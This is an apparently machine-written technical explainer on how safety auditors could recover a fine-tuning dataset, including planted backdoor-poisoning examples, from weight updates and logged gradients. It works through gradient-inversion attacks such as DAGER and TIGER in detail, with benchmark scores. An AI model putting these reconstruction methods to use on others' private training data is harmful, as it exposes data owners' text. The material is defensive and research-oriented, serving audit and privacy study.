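# How much of a fine-tuning dataset can auditors recover from the weight update?

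## What does an auditor hold, and what counts as recovering the data?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already handles general text, using a smaller dataset, so that it answers medical questions, for example, or follows a company's house style. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. The weight update, written ΔW, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. The update depends on the dataset, the training settings and some randomness, so it carries traces of the dataset.

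Safety auditors check a model for hidden or harmful behaviour without having trained it. They have reason to learn about the fine-tuning data from the weight update because developers often keep datasets private and some datasets are too large to work through, as *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes. Privacy researchers study the recovery of training data as a risk in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model while keeping their data and send a central server only gradients or weight updates. Reconstructing the training examples from what the clients send is called gradient inversion. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) recovers batches of up to 128 texts exactly from a single gradient. An auditor usually has less direct evidence, the combined result of hundreds or thousands of training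 steps.

### From text to a weight update

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The length of that list is the model's width. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096, so a text of 300 tokens enters the first layer as a table of 300 rows and 4,096 columns. The embeddings are stored in the model, so anyone who holds the model knows every embedding that could have entered the first layer.

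At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did on the tokens that actually came next. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, writes it as

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights and f_θ for the probability that the model gave to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. When an example consists of a prompt and a response, developers often count only the response tokens in the sum. The prompt still matters, but as context. A secret phrase in a prompt then shapes the training only through the response that follows it.

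The gradient holds one number for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if only that weight increased. Reversing the signs gives the direction and relative size of the weight changes that would lower the loss fastest from the current weights. Developers usually average the gradients over a batch of examples and use the average to update the weights once, which is called a step. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

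The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the latest gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ,

where η is the learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and computes each step from both. A step under Adam thus mixes the current batch with earlier ones. An auditor who subtracts one set of weights from the next does not get the gradient back without those averages.

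Under the simple rule, the weight update after T steps is

ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T).

Each gradient in the sum was computed on a different batch and at slightly different weights, because the earlier steps had already changed them. The finished update contains only the sum.

Many fine-tunes never change the original weight matrices at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a matrix W₀ of size d × k as it is and training two thin matrices beside it, B of size d × r and A of size r × k. The model then computes with

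W = W₀ + sBA, where s = α/r

and α is a constant that the developer picks. The inner dimension r is the adapter's rank. The product BA has at most r independent directions, however many examples went into it. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that ΔW = sBA is zero and the model begins exactly where the base model left off. The pair (B, A) is the LoRA adapter for that matrix. It has r(d + k) trainable numbers where the full matrix has d × k.

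### A running example

Take a base model with the layer shapes of Llama 2 7B, as Savine lists them. It has 32 layers. Each contains four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, through which the model relates tokens to one another, and three matrices of 4,096 × 11,008 (one of them turned on its side) that process each position separately. A developer attaches a rank-16 adapter to all seven. The adapter then has

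16 × 32 × [4 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 3 × (4,096 + 11,008)] = 39,976,960

parameters, or about 40 million, some 0.6% of the 6.5 billion weights in the matrices it modifies.

The dataset has 8,000 examples of 300 tokens each, or 2.4 million tokens. At a batch size of 16, each step averages over 4,800 tokens. The developer trains for 3 epochs of 500 steps each, or 1,500 steps in total. Stored at two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 80 megabytes. At 15 bits per token, the text would take up about 4.5 megabytes. File size alone is not enough to tell how much of the text the adapter retains.

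Eighty of the 8,000 examples are poisoned, meaning that someone planted them to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They could follow the pattern in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), where a harmful request followed by a trigger phrase gets a compliant answer and other harmful requests get refusals. With random shuffling, about 74 of the 500 batches in an epoch contain at least one poisoned example, usually only one of the batch's sixteen.

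Poisoning one percent of the data can be enough to install a backdoor, because the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures containing between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Adding clean data therefore hardly hinders the attacker, but it gives an auditor more to search through. Whether 80 poisoned examples are enough depends on the behaviour. When the same team trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. The running example assumes that 80 are enough.

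### What a server sees and what an auditor sees

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind, whose owners type passwords and private messages into them. They described two protocols. In FedSGD each client computes one gradient over all its local data and sends it. The server averages the clients' gradients, weighted by how much data each client has, and takes one step. In FedAvg each client takes many steps of its own before it sends anything, and the server averages the resulting models. By subtracting the weights it sent out from those it gets back, the server obtains the sum of the client's local steps. Their number is

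local steps = epochs × examples ÷ batch size.

For the running example, that gives 3 × 8,000 ÷ 16 = 1,500 steps. An auditor with a finished adapter is formally in the same position as a FedAvg server whose only client trained for 1,500 steps before sending its update.

The match is useful because most published attacks concern the other protocol. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common label for survey papers in computer security), object that researchers often test gradient inversion on a client that puts all its data into one batch and takes one step, whereas clients in practical systems train for several epochs before sharing the result. They also rank what a server can be expected to know. The protocol gives the server the model, the gradient or update, and the number of examples. The server usually doesn't know the client's learning rate, batch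 size, number of epochs or optimizer, which some attacks on FedAvg need.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and only studies what arrives. A malicious server tampers with the model before sending it out, for instance by inserting a large extra layer at the front that separates a batch's examples in the gradient. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tampering gives much better reconstructions, but clients can easily spot the altered model. An auditor receives the model after training has ended, too late to tamper with it, so only the attacks open to an honest-but-curious server apply to auditing.

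What such an observer has to work with varies a good deal:

| Position | What they hold | Steps summed in it | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated server, FedSGD | One client's gradient and the weights at which the client computed it | 1 | Little, apart from the data |
| Federated server, FedAvg | One client's weights before and after local training | Epochs × examples ÷ batch size | Local learning rate, batch size, epochs, optimizer |
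| Auditor with one gradient | A gradient that the developer logged, and the weights at that step | 1 | The other batches (1,499 in the running example) |
| Auditor with a series of checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | The steps between two saves | The separate batches within each interval |
| Auditor with a base model plus adapter | W₀, B, A and the scaling s | All (1,500) | Every intermediate state, often the training settings |
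| Auditor with a merged fine-tune | W₀ and the sum W₀ + sBA as one matrix | All (1,500) | The same, plus B and A as separate matrices |

Auditors can get more detailed training records only if the developer planned to keep them. Pythia, a family of open models, was released with its training code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states, which let Souly and colleagues resume the original training partway through. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a scheme for verifiable fine-tuning in which the trainer stores checkpoints, activations (the intermediate results of each layer) and gradients. An auditor with access to these records would be in about the same position as a FedSGD server that had received 1,500 gradients.

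The last two rows describe most auditors. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, treat this as the typical situation for open-weight releases such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, where the public can download the base and final models but not the data. They still assume that the optimizer and the number of steps are known, which an uncooperative developer need not disclose. They also explain that missing intermediate checkpoints make recovery harder because an example's gradient may change direction during training, so a comparison made only at the base weights can mislead.

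A developer can merge the update by adding sBA to W₀ and publishing the sum, which spares users extra computation. An auditor who has the right base model can subtract W₀ to recover sBA, apart from rounding error, which can erase part of a small update when the weights are stored at low precision. An auditor who doesn't know which base model the developer used has to identify it first.

In other respects an auditor is better off than a server. Privacy research calls full access to a model's weights white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which only allows queries. An auditor with both sets of weights has white-box access, can run both models on any input, and can take their time. They can also fine-tune their own test models on known data to check how accurate an auditing method is.

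### Grades of recovery

Researchers do not agree on what counts as reconstructing a dataset. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found no consensus on a formal definition or on how to measure success, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, suspect that no single definition could cover every case. For auditing it is more practical to separate several grades, from the most to the least that someone could say about the data:

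1. Exact text. The auditor can write out training examples token for token. For near misses, researchers report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, the overlap of single words and of word pairs between the reconstruction and the true text, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The set of tokens. The auditor knows which tokens occurred but not in what order. McMahan and colleagues already warned of this in a footnote: in a simple model that takes word counts as input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.
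3. Membership of a given document. The auditor already has a candidate text and can tell whether it was in the training data.
4. Proportions of sources. The auditor can say that, for example, a third of the data was computer code, without identifying any one file.
5. Subject or behaviour. The auditor can say what the fine-tune was about or what it taught the model to do. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) works at this grade, with a classifier that recovers the domain of the training data from the fine-tune alone.
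6. The bare presence of a backdoor. The auditor can answer yes or no, and may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

The answers are ordered by how much information they give about the dataset, not by how hard they are to get. The yes-or-no answer ranks last but may still be hard to determine, because it concerns only 80 of the 8,000 examples, and a method that identifies the subject of the other 7,920 may miss those 80 entirely.

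Success at one grade also does not guarantee success at the next. Someone who recovered all 8,000 examples could work out everything else, but someone who recovered fifty would know only that those fifty were members, and might still be badly wrong about the proportions. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) makes this point rigorous by defining each kind of inference as a game between an adversary and a challenger. In the membership game, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary a training example or a fresh one from the same distribution, and the adversary must say which it is. In the property inference game, the adversary must infer a statistical property of the data, such as how common some attribute is. The paper proves that protection against either kind of inference does not in general protect against the other. This is encouraging for auditors, because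 they might be able to recover the mix of the data even when they can't recover any individual document.

In principle, an auditor with a membership test could recover exact text by running the test on every possible text and keeping those that pass. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that this works under certain conditions, which are far from practice. For n training examples and a permitted failure probability of order δ, their argument uses n²/δ candidates and needs a false-positive rate of order δ²/n². With n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, leaving constants aside, that means testing 6.4 billion candidates with about one false alarm per 600 billion tests. Their adversary also designs the training data's distribution, which an auditor cannot do. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^1,350 different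 texts of 300 tokens, so exhaustive testing makes sense only for an auditor who already has a pool of plausible documents.

Even with a pool, false alarms matter more than average accuracy. Suppose it holds a million documents, among them the 80 poisoned ones. A test that wrongly flags one document in a thousand will produce about a thousand false alarms against at most 80 hits. Salem and colleagues recommend comparing any success rate with what an adversary could achieve by guessing from prior knowledge, and they define the advantage as

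(success rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

If one adapter in a hundred has a backdoor, an auditor who declares every adapter clean is right 99% of the time but has an advantage of zero.

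## How can one gradient reveal the text that produced it?

With one gradient logged by the developer and the weights at that step, an auditor can check any guess about the text by computing its gradient and comparing it with the logged one. A correct guess gives the same gradient, apart from rounding. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so for years researchers looked for ways to improve a wrong guess gradually. Later they found a way to test one token at a time, which made exact recovery possible.

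### Guessing an input and matching its gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started with random numbers in place of the input and its label. They computed the gradient g′ that this dummy example produced and measured its squared distance from the true gradient g,

‖g′ − g‖².

The attacker then changes the dummy input and label slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats the procedure. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the attacker adjusts the input the way ordinary training adjusts weights. Each round takes a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives, which measure how the gradient would change if the input changed.

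For text, Zhu and colleagues ran the search on embeddings, then replaced each one with the nearest embedding in the model's table. They tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The search recovered almost all of three sentences from a conference website within about 30 rounds. But this BERT had random weights, whereas an auditor of a fine-tune always has a model that was already trained.

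Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, argued that squared distance is the wrong measure for trained models. The size of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, and it shrinks as training goes on. Its direction says much more about the input. They therefore minimised

1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖),

which is zero whenever the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. The fraction is their cosine similarity. With this objective they recovered recognisable photographs from trained image networks on which the older method had failed. Du and colleagues were less impressed when they tested a range of such attacks on images, and found that they worked only in the early stages of training.

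### Why text was harder than images

*TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why text is harder to recover than images. First, each position in a text has many more possible tokens than a pixel has possible values. Second, a small error in a token number gives an unrelated word, whereas a slightly wrong pixel still looks right. Third, the sensitive part of a text is often a name or a date, which is useless to the attacker unless it is exactly right. The search is also poorly suited to text because it moves through a continuous space in which almost no point is the embedding of a token.

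The TAG attack adds the sum of absolute differences to the Euclidean distance between the gradients. Most entries of a pretrained model's gradient are close to zero, so the few large entries dominate the search when the attack uses Euclidean distance alone.

TAG found many of the right words but put them in the wrong order. In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the gradients of "weather is nice." and "nice weather is." may match the true gradient about equally well. Their attack, LAMP, alternates between adjusting the embeddings, as before, and trying random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a stretch of text. It keeps a rearrangement if it lowers a weighted sum of the gradient mismatch and the text's improbability according to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI.

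On single short sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics books, TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1 (matching words) but only 10.2 on ROUGE-2 (matching word pairs) when recovering text from BERT's gradients. LAMP scored 89.6 and 51.9. Without the GPT-2 term, LAMP's ROUGE-2 fell to 26.6, so about half of the correct word pairs depended on using GPT-2 to favor natural English. That would be a drawback for an auditor looking for a backdoor triggered by a string of nonsense words, because the GPT-2 term would steer the search away from the true text.

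Balunović and colleagues also attacked a BERT model they had fine-tuned for two epochs. LAMP scored 85.8 on ROUGE-1 with the cosine objective and 40.3 with TAG's distance, which supports the argument of Geiping and colleagues about trained models. But TAG's distance usually did better when the batch contained more than one text.

Both attacks did much worse on GPT-2, which predicts the next token, like the models auditors usually examine. *DAGER* reports these scores, ROUGE-1 first and ROUGE-2 second, averaged over 100 batches. Rotten Tomatoes contains film-review sentences, mostly 10 to 27 words long, while CoLA sentences usually have 4 to 9 words.

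| Attack on GPT-2 | Dataset | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | CoLA | 7.0 / 0.5 | 8.0 / 1.4 | 7.8 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 0.4 |
| LAMP | CoLA | 73.3 / 43.3 | 26.8 / 11.0 | 13.4 / 3.9 | 8.9 / 1.9 |
| TAG | Rotten Tomatoes | 7.1 / 0.1 | 7.0 / 0.1 | 6.2 / 0.1 | 6.1 / 0.1 |
| LAMP | Rotten Tomatoes | 31.4 / 9.3 | 11.2 / 0.9 | 6.3 / 0.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |

At batch size 1, LAMP reconstructed "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". An auditor could guess little more than the subject from that. At batch size 8, LAMP recovered almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggested that batches are difficult partly because N texts can be arranged in N! orders that all give the same average gradient, so the search has no clear direction.

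### What the gradient of a linear layer contains

Gradient matching treats the gradient as one long list of numbers to imitate. Exact recovery uses the structure of a small part of it.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, Y = XW. Let X have one row for each token in the batch, b rows in all, and d columns, where d is the model's width. Write E for ∂L/∂Y, the error signal, which records how fast the loss would rise with each entry of the output. The output for token t in column j is

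Y_tj = Σᵢ X_ti W_ij.

Raising the weight W_ij by a small amount therefore raises Y_tj by X_ti times that amount, for every token t. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂W_ij = Σ_t X_ti E_tj, or in matrix form G = XᵀE.

Column j of the gradient matrix G is thus

E_1j x₁ + E_2j x₂ + … + E_bj x_b,

where x_t is the input embedding of token t. Each column is a mixture of the embeddings that went into the layer, and the error signal sets the proportions. However many columns G has, they all consist of the same b ingredients, so the rank of G is at most b.

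If only one token went in, every column is a multiple of its embedding. Geiping and colleagues used this to prove that a single input to a fully connected network with a bias term can be computed exactly, without any search. (A bias is a constant added to the layer's output, and its gradient supplies the unknown multiple.)

With several tokens an attacker has to unmix the columns, and the gradient matrix alone does not determine how. For any invertible b × b matrix Q,

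XᵀE = (XᵀQ)(Q⁻¹E),

so infinitely many sets of inputs fit the same gradient. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, resolved this for image networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU makes about half the entries of the error signal zero, and a wrong unmixing almost always destroys the zeros. This let them recover batches of up to about 25 images exactly, but the cost grows exponentially with the batch size.

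With text, the attacker can skip the unmixing because every embedding that enters the first layer comes from a known list. The attacker only has to check, for each token in the vocabulary, whether its embedding could be part of the mixture.

### The span check, worked by hand

The span of G's columns is the set of all weighted sums of those columns. The span check tests whether a candidate token's embedding lies in that set. The query matrix in the first attention layer suits this check because its inputs are the token embeddings.

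Take a toy model of width three and a text with two tokens, "salt" and "water". Their embeddings are

- salt: (1, 0, 2)
- water: (0, 1, 1)

and the vocabulary also contains "stone", with embedding (1, 1, 1), which is not in the text. Let the error signal be (1, −1, 2) for "salt" and (2, 1, −1) for "water". The columns of the gradient matrix are then

- 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 4)
- −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1)
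- 2 × (1, 0, 2) − 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 3)

The auditor sees only these three columns. In each, the third number is twice the first plus the second, so all three lie in the plane z = 2x + y. The auditor then checks which words in the vocabulary lie in this plane. "Salt" does, since 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, and so does "water", since 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. "Stone" does not, because its third number is 1 and would have to be 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The nearest point in the plane is (1/3, 2/3, 4/3), about 0.82 away. The auditor concludes that the text contained "salt" and "water" but not "stone", without learning the error signal.

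The plane also contains (1, 1, 3) and infinitely many other vectors. Any two of these vectors could have produced the same gradient, unless one is a multiple of the other. The auditor can rule them out only because no token in the vocabulary has such an embedding.

*DAGER* states two conditions under which the span of the columns equals the span of the true embeddings:

1. The batch must contain fewer tokens than the model's width, b < d. If the toy text had a third token whose embedding lay outside the plane, the columns would in general span all of three-dimensional space. Every token in the vocabulary would then pass, "stone" included.
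2. The error signal must have full rank, meaning that no token's row in E is a mixture of the other rows. If the row for "water" were exactly twice the row for "salt", every column would be a multiple of (1, 2, 4). Neither true embedding is a multiple of that vector, so the check would reject both tokens.

Too many tokens therefore cause false alarms, and a deficient error signal causes misses. *DAGER* reports that the second condition holds in practice as long as the loss depends on every token. In a model of width 4,096, a single 300-token text easily meets the first condition, but a whole 4,800-token batch from the running example does not.

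When the conditions hold, a wrong token almost never passes. The span has fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, so it has zero volume there, like a plane in a room, and a random vector has no chance of landing exactly in it. A random vector also misses by a wide margin, with a fraction (d − b)/d of its squared length lying outside the span on average. For b = 300 tokens and a width of d = 4,096, that fraction is about 93%, so the vector's distance from the span is about 96% of its length. Real embeddings are not random, and a wrong token would pass if its embedding happened to be a mixture of the true ones. But the tests on GPT-2 suggest that such accidents rarely spoil a reconstruction.

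### From a set of tokens to whole sentences

The first-layer check recovers tokens but not which text each belongs to. If a batch contains "open the door" and "close the window", all five distinct words pass, but "open the window" could still be one of the texts.

DAGER settles this with the gradient of the query matrix in the second attention layer. The same identity holds there, except that the inputs are now the vectors that the first layer has computed from the tokens. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which means that a causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. The vector that reaches the second layer at position 3 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 3 of the same text. The attack proceeds as follows:

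1. Take the gradients of the first two query matrices and compute a basis for the span of each.
2. Run every token in the vocabulary through the first-layer check. In GPT-2, which adds a position's own vector to each embedding, repeat this for every position, so that the result is a list of candidate tokens for each one.
3. Treat each candidate for position 1 as the start of a text. Run it through the first layer of the model and keep it if the resulting vector passes the second-layer check.
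4. Extend each surviving start by every candidate for the next position, run the longer text through the first layer, and keep the extensions whose newest vector passes.
5. Repeat until no text can grow any further.

Step 4 keeps "Open the door" because its third vector was an input to the second layer during training. "Open the window" produces a vector that no text in the batch produced, so the attack drops it. Llama applies position information only after multiplying by the query weights, so step 2 gives one list of tokens for the whole batch, and step 4 has to try every token on that list at every position.

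The second check matters because the first lets some wrong tokens through. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 texts, the first-layer check left fewer than 300 candidate opening tokens out of about 50,000, and the second-layer check narrowed these to exactly the 32 true ones. Working left to right also greatly reduces the number of tests. With eight texts of 20 tokens and eight candidates for each position, each position requires at most 8 × 8 = 64 tests, or about 1,200 in all.

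On GPT-2, DAGER scored 100 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for CoLA at batch sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8. On Rotten Tomatoes, its scores never fell below 99.3. On SST-2, which also consists of film-review sentences, ROUGE-1 was always 100, but ROUGE-2 was only 86 to 93 because the scoring software gives one-word texts a zero for word pairs. DAGER took 3.5 hours to process a hundred Rotten Tomatoes batches of eight, about two minutes per batch, while TAG took roughly 10 hours and LAMP at least 50. DAGER never computes a full gradient itself and only runs text through the first layer. It can still mix up long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) shows film reviews in which DAGER repeated one sentence in place of the next.

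The method suits auditing in several ways. It needs no labels, text lengths or language model to judge what sounds natural, so it should recover a nonsense trigger as readily as plain English. It works about as well on a fine-tuned GPT-2 as on the original, because the identity G = XᵀE holds for any weights. For a full fine-tune of a model with Llama 2 7B's dimensions, the developer would have to log only two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices per step, about 134 megabytes at four bytes per number.

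A trigger in a prompt should be recoverable even if the loss counts only the response. The GPT-2 tests suggest this, because the attack found every token even though each text had only one label to predict. A token receives an error signal whenever later calculations depend on it, whether or not the model had to predict it. Under next-token prediction, the last token of a text leaves no trace in the inputs because the model predicts nothing from it, even though the model has to predict the token itself.

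### Rounding and noise

In the toy example, changing the last entry of the gradient from 3 to 3.01 raises the rank to three, so every vector technically lies in the span. All real gradients contain small rounding errors like this, so DAGER discards directions in which the gradient matrix is extremely weak. It then accepts an embedding if its distance from the remaining span is below a threshold of 10⁻⁵ in the first layer and 10⁻³ in the second.

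Small thresholds make the attack fragile. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with 16-token texts. On single texts with 32-bit gradients, the attack scored 93.7 on ROUGE-1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every gradient entry reduced the score to zero. On batches of four, storing the gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, also reduced it to zero. Developers commonly train in bfloat16, so a logged gradient may well be in that format.

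Those zeros probably make the approach look weaker than it is. In *DAGER*'s own noise experiment, a version that averages distances over several layers still scored 74.0 on GPT-2 at the same noise level. *DAGER* also reports scores above 99 for Llama 3 models at 16-bit precision, so the score seems to depend on the thresholds and which numbers are rounded.

Kalikman and colleagues' attack, TIGER, avoids a hard threshold. It goes back to adjusting a continuous guess, but minimises the guess's total squared distance from the spans in the first 15 layers instead of matching the whole gradient. It picks the nearest token only at the end. The result doesn't depend on any single layer being accurate, so small errors do less harm. TIGER scored 97.4 on single texts at the noise level where DAGER scored zero, and 94.5 on batches of four in bfloat16. Unlike DAGER, it requires the number of texts and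 their lengths in advance.

### Why encoders such as BERT are harder

BERT is an encoder, a model in which every position can draw on every other. The first-layer check works as it does in GPT-2, because each embedding still depends only on one token and its position. In the second layer, however, every vector depends on the whole text. An attacker can't confirm the first three words before knowing the rest, and so has to test complete texts.

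With eight texts of 20 tokens and eight candidates for each position, there are 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible texts, whereas the decoder attack needed about 1,200 tests. DAGER shortens the search for encoders by finding the end-of-text markers, which reveal how long the texts are. It then looks for the shortest texts first and removes their tokens from the candidate lists before moving on to longer ones. For each position, it keeps only as many candidates as there are texts in the batch. If more than 10 million combinations remain, it tries a random sample of 10 million.

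*DAGER* gives these results for BERT, again with ROUGE-1 first:

| Attack on BERT | Dataset | Batch of 1 | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| LAMP | CoLA | 89.6 / 51.9 | 77.8 / 31.5 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| DAGER | SST-2 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.6 / 93.0 | 74.1 / 59.8 |
| LAMP | SST-2 | 88.8 / 56.8 | 82.4 / 45.7 | 69.5 / 32.5 | 56.9 / 19.1 |
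| DAGER | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 96.5 | 66.8 / 50.1 | 37.1 / 11.4 |
| LAMP | Rotten Tomatoes | 64.7 / 16.5 | 46.4 / 7.6 | 35.1 / 4.2 | 27.3 / 2.0 |

A single text is easy to recover because only one candidate is left for each position. The scores drop fastest on Rotten Tomatoes, which has the longest sentences, and a hundred batches of eight took 195 hours there. Scores on GPT-2 were almost perfect with the same number of tokens and the same model width, so the limit for BERT is the amount of computation the search needs, not a less informative gradient.

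Some newer encoders give the attacker even less to start from because, like Llama, they encode positions only after the query multiplication. The first-layer check then yields an unordered bag of tokens. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that the tokens of two 16-token texts could be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways, and they did not try DAGER on such a model. TIGER instead adjusts all the embeddings in the batch at once. It also requires the guessed tokens to fill the observed span together, since otherwise it tends to return the same text several times. On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million weights, it scored 90.8 on ROUGE-1 for one 16-token text and 60.3 for a batch of 16 such texts, while LAMP stayed below 24. TIGER recovered word order less accurately as texts grew longer. For one 128-token text, it still scored 82.1 on ROUGE-1, but only 43.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest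 sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts.

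## How does batch size limit recovery?

Developers set batch size in examples, but for text, the limit on exact recovery is in tokens. The span check, which tests whether a token's embedding could have contributed to the gradient, works only when the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the model's width. A batch of 64 texts may therefore be within the limit or over it, depending on how long the texts are.

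### Tokens measured against width

*DAGER* compares GPT-2 (width 768) with Llama 2 7B (width 4,096). The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. "Room per text" is the width divided by the batch size, which is the average number of tokens each text can have before the batch exceeds the limit.

| | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2: room per text** | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
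| CoLA (4 to 9 words) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| SST-2 (4 to 13 words) | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (10 to 27 words) | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| **Llama 2 7B: room per text** | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Scores drop when a batch contains too many tokens in total. On GPT-2, a batch of 64 sentences fits only if they average 12 tokens or fewer. Film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes rarely do, and the score falls from 98.0 to 2.8. CoLA sentences are shorter, so a batch of 64 still fits and recovery fails only at 128. On Llama 2 7B, every batch in the table fits. A single long text is no harder to recover than many short ones with the same total length. The attack recovered a 512-token excerpt from a European court case from GPT-2's gradient without an error,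 while LAMP, the older search-based attack, scored 10.1.

Larger models leak more because they are wider, and each additional dimension leaves room for another token before the span fills the whole space. Extra width also makes wrong tokens easier to reject, because a random vector lies farther from the span. With 700 tokens in the batch, that distance is about 30% of the vector's length at width 768 and 91% at width 4,096. At a batch size of 64, GPT-2 Large, which has a width of 1,280, has room for 20 tokens per text. Its recovery score on Rotten Tomatoes was 44.1, compared with 2.8 for the smaller GPT-2. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs did not raise the limit, and the score still fell from 96.4 at a batch size of 32 to 0.8 at 64.

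Once a batch fills the space, every token in the vocabulary passes the check. DAGER then discards the weakest directions of the gradient matrix, keeping at most 748 of GPT-2's 768, so that the check can reject tokens again. This helps most near the limit. On SST-2 at a batch size of 64, where only some batches were too large, it raised the average score from 75.0 to 92.9. On CoLA at 128 it raised the score from 0 to 30.3, but on Rotten Tomatoes at 64 only from 0 to 2.8. *DAGER* describes the decline beyond the limit as gradual, which fits the CoLA result better than the Rotten Tomatoes result.

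Computing time also limits recovery. A hundred batches of 128 Rotten Tomatoes texts took 523 hours on Llama 2 7B, more than five hours per batch. For models like Llama, which leave position information out of the embeddings, *DAGER* estimates that computing time can grow with the cube of the batch size and the fourth power of the text length, so texts ten times as long could take up to ten thousand times as long to recover.

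### The limit in the running example

Each batch in the running example has 16 texts of 300 tokens, or 4,800 tokens in total, and the model's width is 4,096. If the developer trained the full matrices and logged one batch's gradient, exact recovery with DAGER should fail, because the batch exceeds the limit set by the width by 704 tokens. At most thirteen texts, with 3,900 tokens, would fit. All 16 would fit easily in Llama 3.1 70B, which has a width of 8,192. With a LoRA adapter, the limit is much lower because it depends on the adapter's rank instead of the model's width.

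The auditor may still be able to recover the set of tokens. In a Llama model, every occurrence of "the" enters the first layer as the same vector, so the rank of that layer's gradient cannot exceed the number of different tokens in the batch. Ordinary text repeats common words so often that 4,800 tokens should include far fewer than 4,096 different ones. The first-layer check could then reveal which tokens occurred, including those of a trigger phrase. Recovering their order requires the second layer, where the vector for "the" depends on the words before it, so nearly every occurrence counts separately toward the limit on rank.

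Texts that begin identically are an exception, because their shared opening produces the same vectors in the second layer too. If all 16 examples opened with the same 50-token instruction, that layer would receive at most 4,050 different vectors, and the batch would be just within the limit.

Recovery also depends on how the developer computed the gradient. Developers who are short of memory often process a batch in parts, perhaps four texts at a time, and add up the gradients. If they had logged each part's gradient, each would have covered only 1,200 tokens. An auditor negotiating access in advance should therefore ask for the gradients before the developer adds them together.

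### Separating mixed texts

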